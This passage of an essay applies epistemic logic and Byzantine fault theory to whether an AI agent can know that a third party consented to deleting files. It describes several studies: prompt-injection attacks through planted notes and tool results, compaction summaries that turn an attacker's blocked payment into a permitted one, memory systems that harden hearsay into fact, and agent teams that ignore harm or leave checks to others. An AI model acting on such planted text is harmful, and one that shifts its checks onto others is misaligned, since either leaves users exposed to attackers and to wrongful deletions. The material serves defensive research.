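Often the agent that learns of the consent is not the one that acts on it. For example, an orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. A second theorem from the 2016 paper covers such chains. *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination* (Moses, 2019) gives an example of the kind of task the theorem applies to. Charlie must deposit enough money in a frozen bank account before Bob reactivates it, and Bob must reactivate it before Alice cashes Charlie's cheque.

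Actions are *ordered* if each agent acts only after the agent before it has acted. Let ψ be a stable fact that is a necessary condition for the first action, and suppose that all the actions are conscious and that each agent remembers having acted. Then the agent in position j can act only if

Kⱼ Kⱼ₋₁ … K₁ ψ

holds. The second agent must know that the first knows ψ, the third must know that the second knows that the first knows it, and so on.

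Suppose Ana's assistant is now an orchestrator without a delete tool, and a sub-agent has the tool. The orchestrator may send a deletion order only if Ben has consented, and the sub-agent may delete only after the orchestrator has sent the order. By the first theorem, the orchestrator knows that Ben has consented when it sends the order. It remembers sending the order, and it can't stop being true that Ben has consented, so the orchestrator continues to know this. Whenever the sub-agent deletes, the order has already gone out, so the orchestrator's knowledge is itself a necessary condition for the deletion. Applying the first theorem again, this time to the sub-agent, gives

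K_sub K_orch (Ben has consented).

Since knowledge implies truth, the sub-agent must also know that Ben has consented; it isn't enough for the orchestrator to know. The order alone gives the sub-agent all the knowledge the theorem requires if only the orchestrator can send such orders and it sends them only when it knows that Ben has consented. The order isn't enough if an outsider could also send it. It also isn't enough if the orchestrator sends orders based on the line in the notes file, however well the connection between the two agents is protected.

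The theorem on ordered actions doesn't apply to whether Ben's consent is in force, because that isn't a stable fact. The first theorem still supports a weaker conclusion. If the orchestrator may send the order only while consent is in force, the sub-agent must know that the orchestrator knew consent was in force when it sent the order. Ben may have withdrawn his consent since then. If the plain rule also applies to the deletion itself, the sub-agent must know that consent is in force now, and an old order from a careful orchestrator doesn't give it that knowledge.

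The sub-agent also needs a way to learn what the orchestrator knows. Moses cites a 1986 result by Chandy and Misra for asynchronous systems. If the orchestrator doesn't know at first that Ben consented, the sub-agent needs a chain of messages from the orchestrator, possibly by way of others, to learn that the orchestrator now knows. If the sub-agent asks Ben directly and he says yes, it may learn that he consented, but not that the orchestrator has cleared the deletion.

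Clocks and guaranteed delivery times can replace some of these messages. In Moses's bank example, Alice hears from Charlie after two time steps, and Charlie's message to Bob takes at most ten. If Bob always reactivates the account as soon as he gets the message, Alice can wait until the tenth step and cash the cheque without hearing from Bob.

This kind of knowledge is hard to get in a team of language-model agents. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026), each agent has its own context, and information passes between agents only through messages and shared files, so a sub-agent can't see what the orchestrator read before it sent an order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information gets lost at each handover, as when an orchestrator summarizes the user's task and gives a sub-agent only part of it. According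 to *MasDrift* (2026), the user's goal tends to survive such handovers better than the user's limits. A sub-agent that receives only "delete the photo archive" may have the same local state whether the orchestrator checked with Ben, misread a note or never learned that Ben had a say.

Agents may also look less carefully when they work in a team. Srinivasan and colleagues had either one agent or a team of nine build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the model, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility. The task didn't involve consent,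 so this is only indirect evidence about deletion orders. But a sub-agent that assumes the orchestrator must have asked Ben is also leaving the check to someone else, and by the theorem on ordered actions it is not allowed to delete on that basis.

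## Can an agent know anything from a message that might be forged?

The forged run contains one liar, the outsider who planted the line. Computer scientists have studied systems with liars since 1982, when Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine agent may do anything, such as send false messages or misremember its own actions. For a long time, the theory of knowledge in distributed systems covered only milder failures, such as crashes and lost messages. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019) extended it to Byzantine agents in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*. They proved that if even one agent may be faulty, no agent can ever know that an event took place, which seems to make the knowledge rule unworkable.

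### A record that may be entirely false

In the model, agents follow their programs, and an environment controls everything else. It delivers messages, schedules the agents' turns and may make up to f of the agents faulty. The agents have no shared clock, and messages can get lost or arrive late or out of order.

Every event has a fake counterpart. When the environment delivers a message from Ben, the assistant's local state gains an entry such as "received from Ben: yes". The environment can also add that entry when Ben has sent nothing. Only the environment's history, which no agent can read, shows the difference. An agent counts as faulty as soon as it records a fake event, even if it still follows its program.

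Write occurred(e) for "event e really happened" and correctᵢ for "nothing has gone wrong with agent i so far". The theorem is that at every moment of every run,

¬Kᵢ occurred(e) and ¬Kᵢ correctᵢ.

It has four conditions. At least one agent may be faulty (f ≥ 1). The environment can replace agent i's real events with any fake ones. The environment can keep all other agents idle for any length of time. Any beginning of a run that obeys the rules can continue into a complete run.

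The proof of the theorem starts with any run and any moment in it, and constructs a second run in which the environment keeps everyone else idle and feeds agent i a fake copy of each entry that its record gained in the first. Agent i's record at that moment is the same in both runs, so it can't distinguish them. But in the second run none of the recorded events happened, and agent i is faulty. In the first run, therefore, agent i doesn't know that any of the events happened or that it is working correctly. Only agent i has to be faulty, so f = 1 is enough. Philosophers call the second run's scenario the brain in a vat, where all of the brain's experiences are artificial.

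Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems*, stress that the mere possibility of Byzantine agents limits what the correct agents can know, even in a run with no faults.

An agent still knows what its own record contains, so the assistant knows that it has an entry about Ben's yes. An agent can also sometimes find out that it is faulty, for example if its record contains an action that its program would never have chosen, but no self-check can let it know that it is working correctly.

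### Is a planted line the same kind of fault?

Kuznets and colleagues don't discuss language models, so applying their theorem to Ana's assistant is an interpretation. In the archive story, the assistant works as it should. It opened the notes file, which contained the line, and whoever wrote the line is at fault. Even without the theorem, the forged run is enough to keep the assistant from knowing that Ben consented. The theorem adds a run in which the file doesn't contain the line but the assistant's context shows it anyway.

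Some failures of language-model agents resemble that run. Software that summarizes a long conversation may write that Ben confirmed when he never did, which puts a fake event in the assistant's context. But an outsider who can edit one file usually can't fabricate everything else the assistant has read, whereas the environment in the theorem can. How far the theorem applies to these agents therefore depends on its assumptions.

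- **Asynchrony** turned out not to matter. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, extended the brain-in-a-vat result to agents with perfect clocks.
- **Possible corruption of the agent itself** is essential. If a designer could guarantee that the assistant's own record is never false, the second run in the proof would not exist.
- **Authentication** doesn't help. The environment already blocks any real delivery that has no matching send, so a correct agent that receives a message from Ben can rely on Ben having sent it. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, likewise assume that faulty processes can lie but can't impersonate others. The theorem holds anyway, because a corrupted record could also contain the entry "Ben's signature is valid".

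The notes file is less secure than the channels in this model, since anyone who can edit it can write "Ben says yes". So the theorem leaves out the assistant's risk of reading a forged entry, and it concerns a problem that the assistant may rarely face.

### Belief that depends on working correctly

Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, concedes that the result might look devastating next to Moses's principle, since an agent apparently can't react to an event if it can't know that the event happened. His answer goes back to a proposal that Moses made in 1988, which is to require only what the agent would know on the assumption that it is working correctly:

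Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ).

Kuznets calls this "belief", although it has little to do with confidence. Suppose Ben confirms his consent over a channel that only he can use. The assistant doesn't know that he confirmed it, because its context would look the same if a fault in its own software had produced the message. But whenever its context looks like this and it is working correctly, Ben has confirmed. The assistant therefore believes, in this sense, that he did. This belief can be false only if the assistant is faulty.

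The plain rule needs a similar change. No program can guarantee it in a Byzantine system, because a faulty assistant may delete the archive whatever its program is. The coordination problem in *Fire!* includes a requirement called unforgeability, which avoids this difficulty: if a correct agent fires, then a start signal must have occurred at some correct agent. Nothing is required of faulty agents. The same restriction on the consent rule gives

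(does(delete) ∧ correct) → consent.

Moses's proof then works almost unchanged, except that the assistant must be working correctly at both moments being compared. So if deleting is a conscious action for a correct assistant, a correct assistant that follows the restricted rule must believe consent is in force whenever it deletes.

This rule is more lenient than the knowledge rule, but it doesn't help an assistant that relies on the notes file. In the forged run, the assistant is working correctly and Ben never agreed, so in the technical sense it doesn't believe he consented, however convincing the line is. A designer could count every deceived assistant as faulty, but then the assistant would "believe" Ben consented after reading any forged note, and the rule would permit the deletion. To protect Ben, the rule has to define "correct" by how the assistant's own software works, not by whether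 what it reads is true.

### What one message is worth

Messages from other people raise a further problem. Suppose Ana writes to the assistant, "Ben has agreed." If Ana is honest, she believes it. If she is lying, the assistant learns nothing about Ben. Kuznets and colleagues call the combination of these two cases hope:

Hⱼφ = correctⱼ → Bⱼφ.

With Ana as agent j, this means that if Ana is correct, she believes Ben has agreed. If she is faulty, the condition holds whatever she believes. In *Communication Modalities*, Kuznets argues that hope is exactly the information in a message from a sender who may be Byzantine.

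Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, consider messages that a correct sender would send only if it believed φ. An agent i that receives such a message from j comes to believe that, if j is correct, j believes φ. This is written BᵢHⱼφ, where H stands for "hope". But if Ana might be lying, one message from her saying that Ben agreed isn't enough for i to believe that he did (Bᵢφ). The result covers only stable facts, so it applies to Ben having agreed at some point but not to his consent still being in force.

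Sources aren't always either honest or completely unreliable. Kuznets therefore generalizes hope to what he calls creed, in which the listener asks what must be true for each type of speaker to say φ. For type S and speaker a, the content is

Sₐ → Kₐ f(φ),

where f(φ) is the strongest condition that the listener knows a speaker of type S needs in order to say φ. He illustrates it with an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. An islander says of himself and a companion, "At least one of us is a knave." A knave couldn't say this, because it would be true. So the speaker is a knight and the companion is a knave.

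Consent messages often need this kind of interpretation. If Ana writes "Ben is fine with it", she may mean that Ben told her so. If a program that collects replies produces the same sentence, it may mean only that Ben didn't object before a deadline. An assistant that knows how the program works should conclude only that Ben didn't object, even if the program never malfunctions.

### How many confirmations are enough?

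If at most f agents can be faulty, the same message from f + 1 different agents is enough to establish that it is true, because at least one of them must be correct. In the notation of hope, suppose Hⱼφ holds for every agent j in a group of f + 1. For a correct agent j in the group, Hⱼφ implies Bⱼφ. A correct agent's beliefs are true, so φ is true.

Suppose the assistant has reason to think that at most one of its sources is unreliable. Ana reports that Ben agreed on the phone, and the storage service separately reports that Ben approved the deletion in his own account. If Ben never agreed, both reports would be false, which the assumption rules out. The assistant can therefore believe that he agreed. If two sources could be unreliable, it would need a report from a third.

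An assistant that has identified some of the faulty agents needs fewer confirmations. If it believes that a set F of agents is faulty, it can ignore them and needs more than f − |F| independent reports from the rest. If it has identified all f, one report is enough. Schlögl and Schmid give a procedure for building F. An agent first adds any agents that admit to being faulty or have sent a message no correct agent would send, such as a history that contradicts one they sent earlier. It then adds any agent that enough independent sources report as faulty. Each addition may reduce the number of reports needed for the next, so it repeats the process until F stops growing.

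But counting messages isn't enough. Suppose Ana writes in the notes file that Ben agreed, the orchestrator summarizes the file, and a sub-agent copies the summary into a task list. The assistant can now find three consent messages, but one false note would make all three false. Schlögl and Schmid therefore require more than f chains of messages that have no agent in common.

Kuznets and colleagues describe a trickier case. Two investigators each send their findings to a decision-maker through three aides, and at most two of these eight people are faulty. The decision-maker receives six reports, four of which agree. The four matching reports aren't enough, even though they outnumber the people who could be faulty, because both investigators could be lying and honest aides could have passed on their false reports. The decision-maker needs three chains with nobody in common, but the six reports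 contain only two, one through each investigator. The decision-maker may still be able to rule out two lying investigators, depending on how the aides are instructed to react to what they receive.

Kuznets and colleagues prove a theorem about this that sets a condition on the chains along which reports travel, rather than on the number of reports. Roughly, whichever f agents are faulty, some chain must still lead from a witness of the event to the decision-maker without passing through any of them. Taken literally, this is a problem for consent, because every chain may begin with Ben, and he might be faulty too. But on the communicative views of consent, Ben's saying yes is at least part of consenting, so he can't easily give a false report of it. The assistant needs separate routes from Ben, rather than several people who each decide whether he agreed.

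Independence is harder to establish in teams of language-model agents. If an orchestrator sends three sub-agents to find out whether Ben agreed and all three read the same notes file, their answers count as one piece of evidence. Even if they read different files, they may be copies of one model, and a planted text that fools one copy may well fool the others. It would then be hard to justify assuming that at most one of the three is unreliable. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that systems designed to tolerate up to f faulty agents typically guarantee nothing once more than f are faulty.

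### Does the knowledge rule forbid everything?

Someone could use the impossibility theorem to argue that the knowledge rule is useless to Ana and Ben. According to the theorem, no agent can know that an event happened. Ben's giving consent is an event, and the rule permits a deletion only if the agent knows that he consented. The rule would therefore never permit a deletion, even after Ben had confirmed his consent in person.

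The argument is valid for a system that contains the brain-in-a-vat runs, but the definition of knowledge doesn't require a designer to include them. If the designer leaves out the runs in which the assistant malfunctions, then for a fact such as Ben's consent, knowledge in the smaller system amounts to belief in the larger one. The knowledge rule in the smaller system therefore permits deletions once Ben has confirmed over a channel that only he can use.

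An agent can also gain knowledge from messages when the number of possible errors is limited. In *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026), Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues study agents that each start with a one-bit secret (0 or 1) and exchange everything they have heard in calls. At most one transmission error can happen per run. After one call, an agent may hold the right value for another's secret without knowing that it is right, because that call might have contained the error. If it calls the same agent again and hears the same value, it knows the secret, since two wrong values would require two errors. Repeating a call works here because the agents are honest and only the transmission is unreliable, whereas a dishonest agent could give the same false value twice.

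A repair mechanism can even let an agent know that it is working correctly. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, agent A can't tell whether agent B is in state 0 or state 1. A works correctly if B is in state 0 and is faulty if B is in state 1, so it never knows that it is correct. A repair then makes A correct when B is in state 1 as well. A now knows that it works correctly without inspecting itself, because the repair left no possible situation in which A is faulty.

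A designer needs a reason to leave out a run, since otherwise the forged run could be left out along with the brain-in-a-vat runs. The reasons are much better for the brain-in-a-vat runs. An assistant that ever deletes anything will also do so in some run where its whole record is false, so it could guard against such runs only by never deleting. Including them doesn't help anyone choose between a careless assistant and a careful one. Including the forged run does, because an assistant that waits for confirmation from Ben avoids the wrongful deletion and can still delete when he agrees. Outsiders also do plant text in files. To leave out the forged run, a designer would need something that prevents the forgery, such as a signature that only Ben can produce.

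Partial corruptions, such as a summary containing a confirmation that was never given, fall between these two cases. They can happen, so they belong in the system until the designer has prevented them. A designer can prevent many of them, for example by storing Ben's confirmation outside the text that gets summarized. Even then, the assistant's software might fail in a way that nobody included in the system, and the archive would still be lost. The designer therefore still has to ask how probable such failures are.

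## What does an agent's context show about who wrote a message?

The assistant can rely on Ben's yes only if it can tell that the yes came from Ben. Its context is one long text, and the only clues to who wrote each part are the words themselves and the labels that software attaches to them.

### Labels for operators, users and tools

The software around a language model, which engineers call its harness, builds the context from separate messages and gives each one a role. In OpenAI's 2024 *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, the roles are platform, developer, user, agent and tool. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes operators, who build products on the model, from users, who talk to it. Anthropic, operators and users are all "principals", meaning that the model should give weight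 to their instructions. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs" and do not have that status.

A role label records how a text reached the model, not who wrote it. When Ana types a request, the harness labels it "user". When the assistant opens the notes file, the harness labels the contents "tool", whether Ana or an outsider wrote the line about Ben. That label is correct and the same in both the genuine and forged runs, so it doesn't help the assistant tell them apart.

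Text that the user didn't write can also end up under the user's label. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. If a user pastes an email into a message, the email counts as the user's own words. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project's instruction file into a user message, even though the agent can edit that file. Smolagents, a library for building agents, gives tool results the user role by default and merges neighboring messages that have the same role, so Ana's request and a planted line could end up in one message under the user's label.

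The assistant lacks provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of text, kept separate from the text. The notes file's edit log is provenance if outsiders can't alter it. The words "written by Ana" inside the file aren't, because anyone who can edit the file can add them.

Correct labels help only if the model uses them. Fei and colleagues cite work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who trace prompt injection to models that infer who is speaking from how a text sounds rather than from its label. Under the runs definition, the label is part of the assistant's local state whether or not the model uses it, so an assistant could know that a line came from a tool and still treat it like a request from Ana.

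### Planted instructions and planted facts

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection by planting text in a web page, email or file that the agent will open, without having access to the agent itself. The text is often an instruction, and developers tell their models not to follow instructions from these sources. Under the 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, quoted text, attachments and tool outputs count as untrusted, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. Askell and colleagues ask the same of Claude. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but not follow them.

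However, "Ben says yes" is a claim about Ben, not an instruction, and the assistant already has its instruction from Ana. The assistant can follow the developers' rule perfectly by treating the line as information, and still delete the archive because of that information. The consent rule already makes the action depend on whether consent was given, so a forger only has to claim that it was, without giving the assistant any orders.

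### When a summary takes the user's place

When an agent's context is full, the harness can replace the older part with a summary written by a model, which engineers call compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The latest text labeled as the user's was then a model's account of what the user, various documents and possibly an attacker had written.

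This undermines safeguards that derive permissions from the user's request. Progent, the main one in the study, reads the latest user message and lists the tools the agent may use for it, with limits on details such as the payee of a transfer, and blocks all other calls. In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing a planted instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't call for one. After compaction, although neither program has malfunctioned, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent derives a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

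Progent's own integrations derive the permissions only once per session, which would keep the summary out of that step. Fei and colleagues derived them again for each request, because users ask for new things. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when its permissions stayed fixed after the first request, and in 41 of 60 when it got new ones.

Progent received the same summaries as either the user message or a tool result, to test whether their position mattered. The policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was the user message, and in none of 28 when it was a tool result.

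A second experiment tested whether the user could prevent the problem by stating the right account. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, stated a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay this month's rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-5.5. Policies that either model derived from the user's own words never allowed that payment. Under the summary's policy, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini paid the attacker in 33 of 80 test runs.

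GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which wrote the summaries, flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. But they mostly didn't flag an account number in a plain notice, because it looked like any other account number. "Ben says yes" is also a plain statement rather than an instruction.

The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Fei and colleagues mention a Codex user who reported that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorization. Ana's assistant could write "I could delete the archive if Ben agrees" and, after compaction, read in the summary that the owners had approved the deletion.

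### How much can text alone reveal?

One might hope that a better model could spot the forgeries. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this for any check that is text-only, meaning that nothing in its input shows who wrote which part beyond the text itself. Let G be the probability distribution of everything the check reads when a genuine source wrote a certain record, and F the distribution when a forger wrote it. Then

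(share of genuine records accepted) − (share of forged records accepted) ≤ TV(G, F).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that G and F give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no text can come from both.

Suppose 90% of Ana's genuine notes have a date and 60% of forged notes do, and the notes don't differ in any other way. The distance is then 0.3. Here is how three possible checks would do:

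| Check | Genuine notes accepted | Forged notes accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every note | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Accept only dated notes | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Accept half of the dated notes at random | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

No other check does better. If a check accepts dated notes with probability a and undated notes with probability b, the difference is (0.9a + 0.1b) − (0.6a + 0.4b) = 0.3(a − b), which is at most 0.3. The general proof works the same way. Any check accepts each possible text with some probability that can't depend on the author. The difference is largest when the check accepts exactly the texts that are more likely under G than under F, and it then equals the distance.

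If the forger notices the pattern and dates 90% of the forged notes, the distance falls to 0. Any check that uses only the text then accepts forged notes exactly as often as genuine ones, however capable the model running it. A stricter check refuses more forgeries, but it also refuses the same share of Ana's real notes.

The theorem covers everything the check reads, not only the note. The distance grows if the assistant also reads something that would look different in the forged run and that the forger can't influence. A second source can therefore help even when studying the note more closely would not.

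Even a large distance doesn't amount to knowledge. The assistant can know from the text that a note is genuine only if no forger in the system could have produced that text.

### Passing on only what the user wrote

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the safeguard different things to read. The agent still gets the summary. The safeguard gets only the user's own messages, word for word, after a gate has checked three things:

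- **Each message is authentic.** When a message arrives from the user, the harness attaches a tag that it computes with a secret key. A forged message has no valid tag.
- **The order is right.** At each compaction, the harness also tags the whole list of messages in order, so an attacker can't pass off an old request as a new one.
- **The list is complete.** The harness counts the messages it has tagged, and the gate rejects a list that leaves any out.

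If any check fails, the agent isn't allowed to call any tools for that request. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't change what it is allowed to do. The third check matters for consent because a user may cancel a request. Without this check, an attacker could remove the cancellation, and the earlier request would remain in effect with a valid tag.

In 40 test sessions with attacks and no gate, 18 policies included the attacker's account or address, and 7 of the attacker's actions went through. With the gate, no policy included either, and none of the attacker's actions went through while the agent read the summary. Five or six of the policies would still have allowed the attacker's call, because the user's own request had not specified the recipient. The gate also withstood all eight kinds of attack that Fei and colleagues aimed directly at it. The agent completed 26 tasks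 when it worked from the user's messages alone, close to the 27 it completed without compaction, but only 13 when the summary stayed in the user's position.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler fix. Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer program that checks Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues edited a stored summary so that it listed a payment to the attacker as pending from the user. The reviewer approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases before the change and in none afterwards. But in their version of this fix, replayed messages still got through if they came from a file that the agent could write to. The gate stopped those messages.

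The tests of the gate used replayed sessions, not a working product. The gate is secure only if the agent can't reach the secret keys, and it protects only what the user has said. If the user leaves a detail for a document to supply, the limit on text-only checks still applies to that document until something authenticates its source.

This is a serious limitation for the archive, because Ana is the user and Ben isn't. The gate would preserve Ana's request to free up storage, but it wouldn't authenticate "Ben says yes". A designer could have the gate accept Ben's answers from a trusted tool, such as a form in the storage service that only Ben can fill in. The designer would have to apply this trust to individual fields, because any comments the service returned from other people would still be unauthenticated.

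### How hearsay becomes a fact in memory

Many agents also keep a memory between conversations, which changes the text in a different way. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that extract "facts" from conversations and store them. Given a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to admin, mem0 stored a statement that Alice had admin clearance. Both products turned every test remark into a confident statement of fact, while a third system that stored the remarks word for word did this with none.

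Kwon then measured how agents used such memories when deciding whether to give Alice access to files. Alice was only a "viewer", so most of the requests should have failed. When the memory stated flatly that she was an admin, all five models granted 81% of the requests, and they granted just as many when it falsely cited an official system of record. When it said she was "probably" an admin, they granted between 0% and 40%. The models responded mainly to how confident the wording was, not to where the claim came from. The exact percentages matter less than this pattern, because Kwon built the scenarios by hand and the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, are no longer the best available.

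As in the withdrawn run, an agent can act on outdated information without an attacker being involved. In some tests, Alice had been an admin but had since lost the role. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated their record, and the agent wrongly granted no requests. If the change happened elsewhere, the old fact stayed in memory with no sign of its age, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

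Labeling the memory "unverified" helped only partly, and the agents still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests with mem0. A strict instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the agents then passed every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. In Kwon's tests, three models that could also check a staff directory made every decision correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so this result shows only that a reliable second source helps.

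Storing remarks word for word preserves the doubts people expressed, while rewriting or summarizing them can lose information. For example, "I think Ben is okay with it" and "Ben told me to delete it" might both become "Ben approved the deletion". However, storing the exact words doesn't stop an attacker from writing a confident lie.

### When an agent reports that someone agreed

Suppose an orchestrator tells the sub-agent with the delete tool, "Ben has approved this." The sub-agent has received a report that Ben approved, not his approval itself. The report can be false even if nobody is lying, and it may omit a condition, such as Ben's wish to keep the wedding photos.

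Role labels can hide who wrote a message. In Claude Code, the parent agent writes a sub-agent's first message and the harness delivers it under the user's label, as Fei and colleagues found in 78 sub-agent transcripts. If the parent agent writes "Ben has approved this", the sub-agent reads it where it would read a person's own words.

Askell and colleagues say that when one copy of Claude, the orchestrator, directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. Their replies are conversational inputs, which the orchestrator should use as information. A sub-agent's report that the user agreed to something therefore doesn't have the standing of a message from the user. The orchestrator has the authority to order a sub-agent to carry out the deletion, but that authority doesn't allow it to consent on Ben's behalf.

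They also discuss messages in a user's turn that claim to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Unless something verifies the claim, Claude should be wary of giving such a message more trust than it gives the user. The same reasoning suggests that a reported approval deserves no more trust than the agent that reports it. Claude can be less wary when the message asks it to be more careful. This fits the consent rule, which doesn't require an agent to verify a reported refusal. If the orchestrator reports that Ben said no, the sub-agent can leave the archive alone without knowing whether the report is true.

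OpenAI's rules assign authority in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each has a level of authority that settles conflicts between them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. A relayed message can be evidence of this kind, but evidence that Ben would like the archive gone doesn't show that he gave permission to delete it.

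Both documents describe intended behavior. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". So a designer still has to account for runs in which a model mistakes a report for an approval, even though the developer has published a rule against it.

An orchestrator can pass on Ben's own message with proof of where it came from, such as a signed token. This is better than reporting what Ben said, because the sub-agent doesn't have to trust the orchestrator's reading or wording of it.

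### When seeing a message is enough to know

The runs definition makes it possible to state when reading a consent message gives the assistant knowledge. Suppose its local state contains a yes under a label reserved for Ben. The following conditions, which are an inference from the definition, are together sufficient if they hold in every run of the system:

1. **Label:** the harness gives a message Ben's label only if it arrived through Ben's channel.
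2. **Channel:** only Ben can send messages through that channel.
3. **Meaning:** Ben sends a message like this one only if he consents to this particular deletion.
4. **Preservation:** summarizing and storage never produce the same entry from a different message or from none.
5. **Timing:** Ben's consent can't end without changing the assistant's local state.

These conditions are enough for the assistant to know that Ben's consent is in force, because his consent is in force at every moment when the assistant has the same local state. At any such moment, the fourth condition ensures that the entry comes from a real message with the same content. The first two ensure that Ben sent that message, the third that he consented to the deletion when he sent it, and the fifth that his consent is still in force.

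An airline customer's "yes", typed right after the agent has listed the details of a booking change, nearly meets all five conditions. The customer is logged in, the question was specific, and the agent acts at once, before any summary replaces the answer. A designer still has to assume that nobody else is using the customer's account. The line in Ana's notes file fails the first condition because the label "tool" covers anything anyone has written in the file.

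The agent could also know from Ana's message that Ben had agreed, provided that she wrote "Ben agreed" only when he had and that her message met similar conditions.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because a message can show only what was true when Ben sent it. With a complete count of his messages, the assistant could tell that a written withdrawal was missing from the record, but not that he had phoned Ana to withdraw consent. Ana and Ben could agree that a withdrawal counts only once it reaches the assistant. The assistant would then know whether his consent was in force, but Ben could no longer stop the deletion by phoning Ana.

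## What do current agents do when their evidence leaves permission open?

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent searches the bookings, and the result shows one reservation but a match count of two. The user's wording implies that only one reservation fits, and the agent now has evidence against that. If it cancels the reservation it can see, it may cancel the flight of a different Sophia Silva.

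*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests dozens of agents on requests like this one. The tests concern mistaken records, not consent, but Ana's assistant has a similar problem, because whether it may delete the archive depends on a fact that its evidence leaves open.

### When is an act licensed?

Zhao and colleagues start from the idea in linguistics that a request presupposes certain claims, which a listener normally goes along with unless somebody objects. For an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection.

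They define the agent's evidence, σ, as the set of possible states of the world that could have produced what the agent observed. An act is licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- **Settled:** the claim holds in every state in σ, for example because a search that lists all matches returned only one.
- **Answered:** the agent put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user resolved it or authorized the act as it stands.
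- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the claim while the user could still undo the act.

A claim is settled if the agent knows it, in the sense of the runs definition. If the standard allowed only settled claims, it would be the knowledge rule applied to each claim. The other two conditions relax that rule. An agent that has asked may rely on the user's answer, although the user could be wrong. If the user can undo the act, the agent may even go ahead first, as long as it reports the doubt in time for the user to do so.

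This is reasonable when the user has the authority to settle the matter, as with the user's own reservation. It is too lenient for the archive, because the user is Ana and the consent has to come from Ben. If the assistant asks Ana whether Ben agreed and she says yes, the standard permits the deletion, but the assistant doesn't know that Ben consented. To protect Ben, the standard would have to require an answer from him. Disclosing the doubt afterwards doesn't help if the deletion is permanent. If the storage service kept deleted files for a month, the assistant would have to tell Ben, and not only Ana, about its doubt within that month.

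### Lacking evidence and ignoring it

The main experiment has 16 task templates, each a request for one irreversible action on a named record. The agent has tools to search, open records and carry out the action. Its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up, states only its role. Zhao and colleagues varied whether a second record fitted the description and what the search returned about it. They ran each agent about 80 times per condition and counted how often it carried out the action.

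They tested 36 earlier agents from many companies and then the newest Claude and GPT models they could get in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents acted.

| Matching records and search result | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Two matches, first shown, no sign of another | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
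| Two matches, first shown, note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| Two matches, first shown, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two matches, both shown | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two matching records, acting without asking breaks the standard whatever the search returned. But the agents broke it for different reasons.

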